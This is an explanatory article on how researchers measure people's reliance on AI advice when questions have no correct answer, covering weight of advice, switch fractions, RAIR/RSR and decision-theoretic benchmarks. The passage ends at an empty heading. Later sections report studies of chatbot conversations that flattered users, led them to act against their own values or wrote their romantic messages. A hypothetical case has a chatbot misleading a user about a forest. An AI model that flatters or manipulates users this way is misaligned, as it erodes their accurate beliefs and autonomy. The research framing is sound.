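# Human reliance on AI advice when there is no correct answer: recommendations, creative work and ethical dilemmas

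## What reliance on advice is, and when a question has no checkable answer

Reliance on AI advice means acting on what an AI system recommends. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a song to play while cooking, a better ending for a short story, and an opinion on whether to report a friend who has been padding expense claims at work. The person plays the song it suggests, keeps about half of the ending it writes, and, after reading its answer about the friend, decides to talk to the friend before telling anyone else.

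All of this is reliance, at least in part, but it is harder to tell whether it was sensible. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which works well enough for a sum or a medical scan. That definition requires a ground truth, which is an answer independent of the person's own opinion that a researcher can use to score both the advice and the decision. The example of the friend has no agreed ground truth, and it isn't obvious what one would look like for the song.

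### Reliance and trust

Trust is an attitude toward an advisor, while reliance is a behavior. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. After a bad experience, the judge may distrust the system but still base sentences on it, perhaps because there is no alternative or because using it relieves the judge of some responsibility.

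Trust and reliance can differ just as easily in everyday requests. Playing a recommended song takes almost no trust, because a bad song wastes only three minutes. Someone might also think the chatbot's advice about the friend is excellent but lack the nerve to act on it. In both cases, a questionnaire about trust would be a poor guide to behavior.

Researchers have not consistently distinguished "trust" from "reliance". Eckhardt and colleagues report that many philosophers deny that anyone can trust an inanimate object, so on this view a person can only rely on a machine. But Wickens, writing about cockpit automation in 1995, defined a pilot's trust as the extent to which the pilot believed, and behaved as if, the automation would do its job. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments and proposes treating trust in AI as "calibrated reliance". A study with "trust"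 in its title may therefore have measured either a feeling or a choice, and readers have to check its methods to find out which.

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice as communication about a future action, with real or apparent intent to guide that action, in the context of a decision. It excludes AI that acts on its own rather than leaving the decision to a person. By that standard, a chatbot that names a track is giving advice, but a streaming service that simply starts the next one is not. The story ending is harder to classify, because the advice is a finished piece of text and the writer's only decision may be not to delete it.

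### The judge-advisor system

If the person had meant to play that song anyway, the chatbot made no difference, but an observer who saw only the recommendation and the choice couldn't tell. Experimenters deal with this by asking for an answer twice, in a design called a judge-advisor system. They usually trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The "judge", the person who has to decide, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, then answers again. Researchers treat movement toward the advice as evidence of reliance. For numerical questions, they express it as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge covers. A trial is uninformative if the judge and advisor agreed from the start, because the judge had no reason to move.

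Many experiments don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. *For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) classified 55 experimental studies of reliance on AI by their design. According to the tables in its *Supplementary Material* (2024), 29 of the studies showed participants the advice after they had formed an answer and 26 showed it before, with one study on both lists. An experimenter who skips the first answer can still estimate the average effect of the advice by giving it to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves, but can't tell which participants it influenced.

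Asking people for their own estimate first also has a drawback, which *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) attributes to anchoring. People who have already committed to an estimate weigh advice against it, and discount the advice more than they would have if they had seen the advice first. The design may therefore understate how much people rely on advice in ordinary life, where they often ask before they have thought.

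Psychologists developed the method on a rather narrow set of questions. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical behavioral experiment, participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their answers. They cannot choose whether to get advice, they decide within minutes, and often their only incentive is a payment for accuracy. Kämmer and colleagues observe that unsolicited advice from anonymous strangers plays only a minor role outside the laboratory. They also doubt that averaging one's own opinion with the advisor's, a common benchmark for good use of advice, is appropriate when the decision maker cares about more than accuracy.

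The person in the kitchen doesn't fit this template well, because they asked for the advice and probably had no song in mind beforehand. An experimenter could require them to make a first choice, but would then be studying someone with a preference to defend.

### Laughlin's continuum and McGrath's circle

Since the 1980s, psychologists who study groups have had terms for the difference between tasks that have a correct answer and tasks that don't. Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a continuum. At one end are intellective tasks, such as most geometry or physics problems, which have a correct answer that one member can demonstrate to the others. At the other end are judgmental tasks, such as deciding which of two website designs is more appealing, where the group makes an evaluation that can't be proved correct.

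A task's place on the continuum depends on how demonstrable its answer is. Laughlin gave four conditions for demonstrability. The group's members must share a system of ideas in which the problem has a solution, such as algebra, and they need enough information to solve it. Members who can't find the answer must know enough to recognize it when someone else proposes it, and those who can find it need the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others. Demonstrability therefore depends on the people as well as the question, so a correct proof that only three specialists can follow may not be demonstrable to a committee of laypeople.

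Bogert explains that Laughlin's intellective tasks even include some whose correct answer is the consensus of experts. An answer key can therefore consist of opinions, as long as everyone agrees on whose opinions count.

In 1984, Joseph McGrath placed the continuum within a broader classification of group tasks. He arranged eight types of task in a circle with four quadrants: generating plans or creative ideas, choosing answers, negotiating over conflicting viewpoints or interests, and executing tasks in contests or physical performances. Neighboring types resemble each other more than distant ones. Laughlin's continuum lies inside the "choose" quadrant, with intellective tasks on one side and what McGrath called decision-making tasks on the other. Decision-making tasks rest on "peer consensus about what is morally right or what is to be preferred".

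Bogert used the circle to choose tasks for three experiments on algorithmic advice: one with a correct answer, one creative, and one on whether to grant a suspect bail, where public safety conflicts with the interests of someone who may be innocent. The experiments did not cover the "execute" quadrant, because tasks such as digging a hole or playing a match do not produce a recommendation.

This map puts the story ending under "generate" and both the song and the friend under decision-making. Grouping those two together seems too coarse for studying reliance, because a person will know within minutes whether the song was a good choice but will get no comparable feedback on the decision about the friend. Both schemes also describe groups, which can settle a matter of taste by agreeing on it, whereas one person using a chatbot has no peers to agree with.

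### Four kinds of question that studies call subjective

A subjective task is one whose answer depends on someone's taste, values or aims. Studies use the term for at least four kinds of question, and a researcher could check different things in each.

Some questions about taste have an answer that anyone can check, such as where a song will stand in next week's chart. Each listener's liking for the song is subjective, but anyone can look up its position a week later, and an experimenter who uses an old chart already knows it. If the advisor predicts position 12 and the song reaches 15, the advice was off by three places. Researchers can therefore pay participants for accuracy and sort the advice into good and bad, as they would with estimates of a river's length. Experiments on algorithmic advice have used song rankings as a subjective task, but in this sense the rankings are hardly subjective.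 The chart doesn't show whether the song is any good, or whether a particular listener should play it.

The question "Will I enjoy this film?" also has an answer, but only the viewer can supply it, and only after watching. The request for a song to cook to is similar. Researchers can collect a prediction beforehand and a rating afterward. If an advisor predicts four stars and the viewer gives two, the advisor has made a measurable error. But the rating is an imperfect standard. People may rate the same film differently on different days, so even an ideal advisor would sometimes be wrong. Seeing the prediction may also change the rating. And because the viewer watches only one film that evening, nobody finds out whether they would have enjoyed the rejected one more. With short items such as jokes, researchers can avoid this last problem by having participants go through the whole set.

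A better ending for a story is not an item on a list. Many endings would do, nobody has yet thought of most of them, and a writer can take the idea from a suggestion while throwing out every sentence. There is no obvious unit for the distance between two endings either, so "how far did the writer move?" has no simple reading. Researchers can still check a good deal:

- whether the ending keeps to the word limit, and whether a character who died on page two is alive again on page nine;
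- how readers rate versions that writers produced with and without help;
- how much of the suggested text survives into the final version;
- whether stories by many writers have become more alike.

None of this identifies a correct ending. If readers rate two quite different endings eight out of ten, a writer who turned one down for the other has not wrongly rejected good advice. Readers' ratings may even be the wrong test if the writer wanted something that most readers dislike.

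The case of the friend with the expense claims raises a question of value, though parts of it are factual. The user can check whether the employer's rules require staff to report such things. Researchers could estimate how often people in this position suffer retaliation, or ask the user a year later whether they regret their decision. They could also test whether the chatbot gives the same advice when the user rewords the story, or compare its advice with what most people would say. But two people might agree on all these facts and still disagree about what to do, because one gives more weight to loyalty and the other to fairness toward colleagues.

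Philosophers dispute whether a question like this has a true answer, but the dispute makes little difference to the design of an experiment. If the question has no true answer, there is no answer key to find, and even if it has one, experimenters have no procedure for finding it that informed people on both sides would accept. Scoring participants against the experimenter's own view would measure agreement with the experimenter. Expert consensus can serve as an answer key elsewhere, but it helps little when people also disagree about who the moral experts are. A researcher could build an answer key from moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, but those are mostly not the questions people want advice on.

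A study can ask different kinds of question about the same subject. Given a single song, participants could be asked to predict its chart position or how much they will enjoy it, to write another verse, or to say whether a radio station should refuse to play it.

### How many reliance studies use subjective tasks

Schaschek and colleagues narrowed 5,721 database hits to 55 studies and coded each study's task as having a subjective or an objective solution. They coded 13 tasks (24%) as subjective and 42 as objective.

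The count of 13 studies without an answer key is probably too high. The tables together show that seven of the 13 paid participants according to their performance, which requires some way of scoring answers. One of the seven, by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, examines how a model's accuracy affects people's trust in it, and a model can only be accurate about something that has an answer. That leaves six of the 55 studies, including one on job recommendations and one on teachers' acceptance of computerized expert models. Some of these six may also have had an answer key, since a study can have one without paying for performance.

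The only study on the list with ethics in its title, a 2023 experiment by Narayanan, Yu, Ho and Yin on AI-assisted ethical decision making, is oddly classed as objective. Counting it as subjective would raise the subjective share to 14 of 55, or 25%.

Schaschek and colleagues excluded studies of co-creation from their sample, so it could not include experiments on story endings. The sample also misses nearly all the work on people who take their personal and moral questions to current chatbots, because its newest study dates from 2024.

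## How reliance is measured, and which measures need a correct answer

Researchers can measure how much someone relied on advice without knowing whether the advice was good. They need a record of the advice and of what the person did, ideally with the person's answer from before they saw the advice. They need a correct answer to judge whether the person relied too much or too little, so measures of over-reliance and under-reliance don't work on questions of taste and value.

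### Weight of advice

The weight of advice (WOA), the usual measure for numerical answers, has a simple formula:

WOA = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone rates a song 40 out of 100, sees an AI system's rating of 60, and changes their own rating to 50. The WOA is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, because they moved halfway to the AI's rating. A WOA of 0 means they kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the advice. The formula doesn't use a correct answer, so it works equally well for rating how wrong a lie is and for estimating the length of a river.

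The ratio can fall outside that range. If the same person drops to 30, perhaps because they distrust the AI's taste, the WOA is −0.5, and if they jump to 70, it is 1.5. Many researchers trim such values, recording anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did this in *Algorithm appreciation*, which reports experiments comparing advice from people with advice from algorithms. Trimming stops a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also treats someone who moves away from the advice as if they had ignored it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that trimming may skew the mean toward the center and hide the true size of the effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists who estimated tumor cell percentages with AI help.

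A different problem arises when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero and the WOA is undefined. Experimenters have to leave those trials out, so the average excludes anyone who agreed with the AI from the start. Trials where the two nearly coincide stay in, but *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can be unstable. For example, someone who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and settles on 62 has moved only three points but has a WOA of 3.

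Rosbach and colleagues describe a variant that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final answer and the advice. The score doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. With a first answer of 40 and advice of 60, a person who moves up to 45 scores 0.25, and so does one who moves down to 30.

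An average WOA also does not show how individuals behaved. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the AI's answer, or that half the people adopted it and the other half ignored it.

### Agreement and switching

When people choose between options, the simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all their decisions that match the advice. It doesn't require people to answer before they see the advice, but it can't distinguish choices influenced by the advice from choices that would have matched it anyway.

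The switch fraction removes the coincidences by counting only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer / all initial disagreements

Suppose a listener picks a song from each of ten pairs, and an AI system makes the same pick in six. After seeing the system's picks, the listener switches in one of the other four. The agreement fraction is then 70% (seven of ten), but the switch fraction is 25% (one of four).

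Agreement and the switch fraction can both be calculated without a correct answer, since neither formula contains one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both measures presume a known ground truth, which would make them useless for matters of taste, but this seems too strong. Both do require a fixed set of options. If someone first plans to say nothing about a friend's expense claims, reads advice to report them, and decides to talk to the friend instead, the advice probably changed the decision, but the switch fraction records no reliance.

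Ibrahim and colleagues' other objections are stronger. A chatbot may argue for both options or refuse to pick one, and its influence can build up over a long conversation with no single moment of decision. A user may also accept its argument but reject its recommendation, and it isn't clear whether that should count as reliance.

### Comparisons between groups and between advisors

Some experiments isolate one feature of advice by varying it at random. Logg and colleagues showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the person's weight. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 participants in an earlier experiment. Some were told that the number came from people, and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. The mean WOA was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with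 the human one.

Both groups received the same number, so the quality of the advice can't explain why one group gave it more weight. But the comparison doesn't show which group gave it the right weight, or how people respond when an algorithm and a person recommend different things, as they often do outside the laboratory.

An experimenter can also randomize what the advice recommends. For example, one group might read advice to report the friend and another might read advice not to. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose to report, the direction of the advice made a difference of 30 percentage points. This method suits moral questions well because it doesn't require a first answer or a view on who is right.

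It yields only an average, though, and doesn't identify who was swayed. The 30 points are the share of people who would follow the advice in either direction minus the share who would do the opposite of what it recommends, so the share who reacted could be larger. The experimenter also has to supply advice in both directions, including advice the AI system might never give a real user.

Other studies let people choose an advisor, but the choice may not indicate reliance, because people don't necessarily make more use of the advisor they prefer. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants got advice from models whose input variables had been picked by an algorithm, a human expert, or the two together. Overall, they preferred the combination to the expert and the expert to the algorithm, but the experimenters found no significant effect of the method on how much participants relied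 on the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that the preferences people formed while reading advisors' responses shifted when they had to select an advisor for new tasks.

### Overlap between a text and its suggestions

With a story ending, a researcher can look for the AI's words in the finished text. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) uses two formulas:

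acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

AI reliance = characters in the final text that came from the AI / all characters in the final text

A writer who accepts 5 of 20 suggestions has an acceptance rate of 25%. If they then delete most of what they accepted, so that only 100 of the final 2,000 characters came from the AI, their AI reliance is 5%. AI reliance is therefore usually the better measure of what the AI contributed. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) uses both measures and adds the rate at which writers modify suggestions.

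Counting characters misses borrowed ideas. A writer who takes a plot twist from a chatbot but writes every sentence in their own words scores close to zero. Ibrahim and colleagues propose also measuring similarity of meaning, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph. That could catch the plot twist, but two people's texts about the same story will be somewhat similar anyway.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measure the influence of AI suggestions against a baseline. Their 47 participants wrote about an O. Henry short story, with an AI suggestion for some tasks and without one for others. Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the same fixed suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen it. Only the extra overlap in responses by people who had seen the suggestion counts as evidence of influence. They call the result "adoption" and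 distinguish it from overreliance, because a writer may want their work to resemble a good AI text.

### Overreliance, underreliance and two ratios

When the correct answer is known, researchers can sort advice into correct and incorrect. The older method counts how often people's final answers match incorrect advice (overreliance) and how often they differ from correct advice (underreliance). In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object that this method doesn't separate the advice's influence from coincidental agreement. Someone who makes a mistake alone, sees the AI make the same one and sticks to it counts as overreliant, although the AI only confirmed what they already thought.

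Schemmer and colleagues therefore collect a first answer and drop the cases in which it matched the advice. In a task with two options, four outcomes remain:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | correct | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | correct | wrong | underreliance |
| correct | wrong | correct | correct self-reliance |
| correct | wrong | wrong | overreliance |

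Two ratios summarize them:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases of correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases of correct self-reliance / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to switch would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this in practice, because some AI errors are random and occur without warning.

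In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI system disagree 100 times on a two-option task. The AI is right in 60 of these cases, and the person switches to its answer in 42 of those 60, so the RAIR is 42/60 = 0.70. The person is right in the other 40 and keeps their own answer in 20 of them, so the RSR is 20/40 = 0.50. This person follows most of the correct advice but also half of the incorrect advice.

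Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and someone who never does has an RSR of 1. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, about 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right half the time. In the group that saw no explanations of the advice, the RAIR was 29.6% and the RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice, but people who rarely switch would also have a high RSR.

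But an RSR of 71.9% means that participants switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost exactly as often as they switched to correct advice. They seem to have been reluctant to switch rather than good at spotting errors. Participants who saw explanations switched to correct advice in about 39% of cases and to wrong advice in about 31%, which is some sign that they could tell the two apart.

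*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) is the best guide to current practice. It reviews 22 papers that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen overreliance, eight underreliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Twenty collected a first answer in at least part of the study. Ten papers followed the older approach, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or detrimental.

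Papers may use different formulas for the same term. Raees and Papangelis divide cases of overreliance by all initial disagreements, which gives 20/100 = 20% in the example above. Dividing by only the disagreements in which the advice was wrong gives 20/40 = 50%. Overreliance figures from two papers are therefore not directly comparable unless they use the same denominator.

All these measures of appropriate reliance require a correct answer. Raees and Papangelis included only papers that used at least one of them, so a study of moral dilemmas without correct answers could not have qualified. They note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed ground truth and call suitable measures for it "highly underexplored".

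### The same 100 disagreements without a key

In the example, the person switched 42 times when the AI was right and 20 times when it was wrong, or 62 times in 100 disagreements. Without an answer key, the researcher would know only the switch fraction, 62%.

The same 62% switching rate could come from a nearly perfect judge, who switches in all 60 cases where the AI is right and in only 2 of the 40 where it is wrong, for a RAIR of 1.00 and an RSR of 0.95. It could also come from a very poor judge, who switches in 22 of the 60 and in all of the 40, for a RAIR of 0.37 and an RSR of 0. The first ends up with 98 correct answers and the second with 22. Even this range assumes that the AI was right in 60 cases, which a researcher without an answer key wouldn't know.

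The same problem arises in experiments where people see the advice before giving any answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyze such experiments in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, and separate how much people rely on the advice from how well they judge when to follow it. By their equations, if an AI system is right in 70% of cases and people accept 70% of its recommendations, the accuracy of the final decisions could be anything from 40% to 100%.

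*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how knowing the correct answers can change the interpretation of a result. In the experiment, some participants saw a separate AI assessment for each type of input as well as the overall recommendation. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it also lowered the share of incorrect advice that participants overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. The extra information had therefore made them more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. On a question of taste, the experimenters would have seen acceptance rise but could not have told whether reliance had improved.

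### The best attainable decision

Even when there is an answer key, counting correct and incorrect advice has the weakness of judging decisions in hindsight. If an AI system is right nine times out of ten and a person with nothing else to go on follows its advice, the cases where it is wrong count as overreliance, even though following it was sensible. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with the best possible decision-maker with the same information.

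Their framework comes from statistical decision theory. Besides the decision itself, it has three main ingredients:

- the state, which is the fact that determines how well a decision turns out, such as whether a hotel review is fake;
- the signal, which is everything the person sees before deciding, including the review, their own first answer, the AI's recommendation and any explanation;
- the payoff, which is a scoring rule that gives a value to each decision in each state.

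The framework also requires a model of how often each signal goes with each state. An ideally rational decision-maker knows this model and, whenever the first answer and the AI's recommendation differ, picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The average payoff from doing so is the benchmark, and nobody can expect to beat it. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the rational decision-maker follows the AI. A lower baseline is the payoff from always following whichever source is better on average.

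The 100 disagreements can serve again, with one point for each correct answer. Always following the AI earns 60 points and never following it earns 40, so the baseline is 60. Suppose that the only useful clue is the length of the review: the AI is right about 50 of the 60 short ones but only 10 of the 40 long ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on short reviews and oneself on long ones, which earns 50 + 30 = 80 points at a reliance level of 60%. (The nearly perfect judge must have had better clues than length.)

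The person in the example had a reliance level of 62% and earned 62 points, 42 by switching and 20 by not switching. The amount of reliance was almost ideal, since a rational decision-maker forced to switch 62 times could still expect 79 points. Of the 18 points between the person and the benchmark, 1 comes from relying too much and 17 come from relying in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a fraction of the distance between baseline and benchmark, which is 20 points here.

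Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with AI advice, and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and confirmed that people accepted the AI's answer too often, but found that this explained little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answer.

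Different subjective questions lack different things needed to measure reliance. For a song recommendation, the state is missing, because how much the listener will enjoy the song is known only afterward. For a story ending, the problem arises earlier, because the writer isn't choosing between two finished answers and may combine them.

In the case of the friend with the expense claims, there is no agreed payoff, because people who agree on the state may still place different values on reporting. Without an agreed payoff, there is no best attainable decision, so there is no appropriate level of reliance and no loss to divide into parts. The person's actual reliance level can still be calculated, but it is the same as the switch fraction.

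An experimenter could supply a payoff. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) recommends giving participants a scoring rule, because without one there is no defined best action. In an experiment about the friend, the rule might pay a dollar for choosing what most people would choose. The best action would then be to predict the majority's choice, which isn't what someone who asks for moral advice wants to know.

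### Why the benchmark for weight of advice is one half

Studies of numerical advice often treat a WOA of 0.5 as the right amount of reliance. Logg and colleagues explain that someone who wants to be accurate should generally average their own answer with the advice of one randomly selected person. People usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, which makes their answers less accurate.

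The argument depends on errors canceling out. Suppose a judge and an adviser each estimate the length of a river. Neither tends to guess high or low, and their errors are unrelated and have the same variance, σ². If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the combined estimate has a variance of (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half the variance of either estimate alone.

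Better advice deserves more weight. If the advice is r times as precise as the judge's own estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance, the best weight is r/(1 + r). That gives 0.5 when the two are equally precise and 0.8 when the advice is four times as precise. So 0.5 was probably too low a standard even for the photograph experiment, where the advice was the average of 415 guesses and was one pound off the true weight.

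This works only if both numbers are estimates of the same quantity. If one viewer gives a film 80 and another gives it 40, both may have reported their own enjoyment exactly, and the average of 60 would describe neither viewer's enjoyment. The same problem arises when two people rate how wrong it is to report a friend. Averaging their ratings may be a decent compromise, but there is no reason to call the average more accurate, and a WOA of 0.3 is not evidence that someone gave the advice too little weight. For taste, the benchmark makes sense only when the advice is a prediction of the person's own later rating.

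### Majority and expert labels as a substitute key

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can use the most common answer or an expert's answer instead. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes this practice in machine learning. When annotators disagree about how to label a piece of text, dataset developers often take a majority vote, average the ratings or let an expert decide, and then treat the result as the ground truth.

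Treating the majority's label as correct is reasonable when disagreement is noise. If nine annotators out of ten see a cat in a photograph, the tenth probably wasn't paying attention. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that disagreement may not be noise when the true label varies by person. A remark may be offensive to some people and not to others, and members of the group it targets often disagree with the majority.

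Low agreement is common on such tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites Cohen's kappa values of 27% for a dataset of emotions in text and 46% for one of hate speech. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 100% is perfect agreement.

If a study of reliance used the majority's answer as the key, it would score a difference in values as a mistake. Suppose 100 people consider the friend's expense claims. Seventy would report the friend, and 30, who care more about loyalty, would not. The key is therefore "report", and an AI system advises everyone to report. Only the 30 disagree with the advice, and all of them are wrong according to the key. If they all keep their answer, their RAIR is 0 and they count as underreliant. If they all switch, it is 1.

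An AI system that talked every member of the minority out of their values would thus get a perfect score on this measure. The RSR can't offset this because it covers only cases in which the advice contradicts the key, and there are none here.

An expert label has the same effect unless the disagreement is about something the expert knows better. A lawyer can correct someone who wrongly believes that the law requires them to report a colleague, but the lawyer's view on whether loyalty should outweigh fairness is just another opinion. A majority label is a good answer key for questions about the majority, such as whether most of an audience will find a joke offensive.

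Even then, it matters how the labels were made. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a shift from annotators writing their own labels to checking labels proposed by a model. Annotators who check labels are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree with it. An answer key made this way already reflects people's reliance on AI, so an experimenter who used it to judge reliance would partly be checking one AI system's answers against another's.

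## What could make reliance appropriate without a correct answer

A researcher who uses the majority's answer as a key is still asking whether the advice was right. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a different approach for subjective and open-ended uses of large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind today's chatbots. They want researchers to look at what happens to users afterward, and they redefine the usual terms to match:

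| | The user gets the outcome they wanted | The user doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user relied on the LLM** | appropriate reliance | overreliance |
| **The user didn't rely on it** | no term | underreliance, if only relying would have produced the outcome |

Researchers can check the outcome of a factual question at once, but they may have to wait days or weeks to see the outcome of advice. For subjective tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using surveys and long-term tracking to learn whether users reached their goals, whether their well-being stayed steady or improved, and how they behaved later.

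Of these definitions, only the one for underreliance compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. If 300 people apply for a job and one of those rejected had a chatbot's help, that person counts as overreliant, even if they would have been rejected without it. Someone who follows terrible advice and gets a good result by luck counts as relying appropriately. An experimenter could fix this only on average, by choosing at random who gets the advice.

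At least seven standards could replace correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues adopt two of them in their proposal, the user's well-being and the user's goals. They also discuss loss of skills and loss of variety, but as possible harms of overreliance rather than as part of its definition. They don't propose measuring whether a decision fits the user's values, whether the user would endorse it after reflection, or whether the user understands the reasons for it.

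### Later satisfaction and well-being

People who ask for personal advice usually have to live with the result. If someone moves to another city on a chatbot's advice and is happy with the move, an outsider who calls this a mistake needs a good argument. Satisfaction is also fairly easy to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues mention mood surveys, scales of stress or anxiety, and behavior that indicates satisfaction with a decision as possible measures.

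Ratings given right after a conversation are a poor test of whether reliance was appropriate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that risked giving users false beliefs or leading them to judge or act against their own values. In user feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that users enjoy flattery, though Sharma and colleagues also consider whether people have a robust desire to defer.

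Waiting a year to measure users' satisfaction would let the effect of flattery fade, but it would also give them time to get used to whatever they chose. They never find out how the alternative would have felt. Their satisfaction also doesn't reflect how the choice affects other people. Someone who decides to ignore a friend's false expense claims may be satisfied with that decision while the employer keeps paying the claims.

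### The user's own goal

A researcher can measure success by the user's own goal. The user states an aim before asking for advice, such as finishing a story by Friday or making readers cry, and the researcher later checks whether they achieved it. This doesn't require a theory of well-being. A writer who hated the process but produced the ending they wanted would count as successful.

One difficulty is that people other than the user have goals too. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao gives the example of a job seeker who has an LLM write a cover letter. The job seeker wants the letter to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be factual and open about how it was produced, and other applicants want fair competition. Liao, who also coauthored the proposal by Ibrahim and colleagues, calls defining appropriate reliance a "wicked problem" because there may be no single correct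 way to resolve such differences.

Goals also change during a conversation. Someone who starts out wanting to stop a friend's fraud may end up wanting only to avoid a quarrel, and succeed. A researcher who recorded the goal beforehand would notice the change, but judging the advice by that original goal would mean counting good advice as a failure whenever it persuaded someone to give up a bad goal.

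### Fit with values held beforehand

Values are more stable than goals. Sharma and colleagues define values as the deeper principles that shape a person's judgments across many situations. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

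They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person, falsely, that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might get the facts right but pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, when they had always felt the opposite. Or the person might keep their beliefs and priorities but, short of time, submit a chatbot-written public comment that doesn't express their position.

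This standard can conflict with achieving a goal. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users word for word, including emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three to four hours before replying. Users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Some may well have got the date they wanted, but the other person was getting to know them through messages Claude had written.

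An experimenter could ask participants to rank their values a week before giving them advice, then check whether their decisions fit the ranking. Sharma and colleagues had only transcripts, which rarely reveal a user's values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, they found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development. These figures show where users hand over personal decisions, but not how often those decisions went against their values.

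A person's prior values can be the wrong standard for judging whether reliance is appropriate, because some values are bad. Suppose someone believes that loyalty excuses almost anything a friend does. Advice to keep quiet about the friend's expense claims would fit this value, and advice that made them question it would seem like interference. Values can also be too general to determine a decision. Most people care about both loyalty and fairness, so either speaking up or keeping quiet would fit their values.

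### Endorsement after reflection

Under a more flexible standard, reliance can be appropriate even if a person's values change, as long as they would approve of the change on reflection. To measure this, a researcher could go back to the person months later, present the best arguments on each side, including any the chatbot left out, and ask whether they would follow the advice again.

The closest evidence of this from real conversations is regret that users expressed without being asked. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had acted on Claude's advice and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

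Regret differs from reflection, though. People can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly through no fault of their own, or defend a foolish one because admitting the mistake would hurt. Advice can also influence how people later reflect on it. If a chatbot persuades someone that loyalty is childish, they will probably endorse having reported their friend, but if it persuades them of the opposite, they will probably endorse having kept quiet. The test is more convincing if the arguments people consider when they reflect come from a source other than the original advisor.

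### Understanding the reasons

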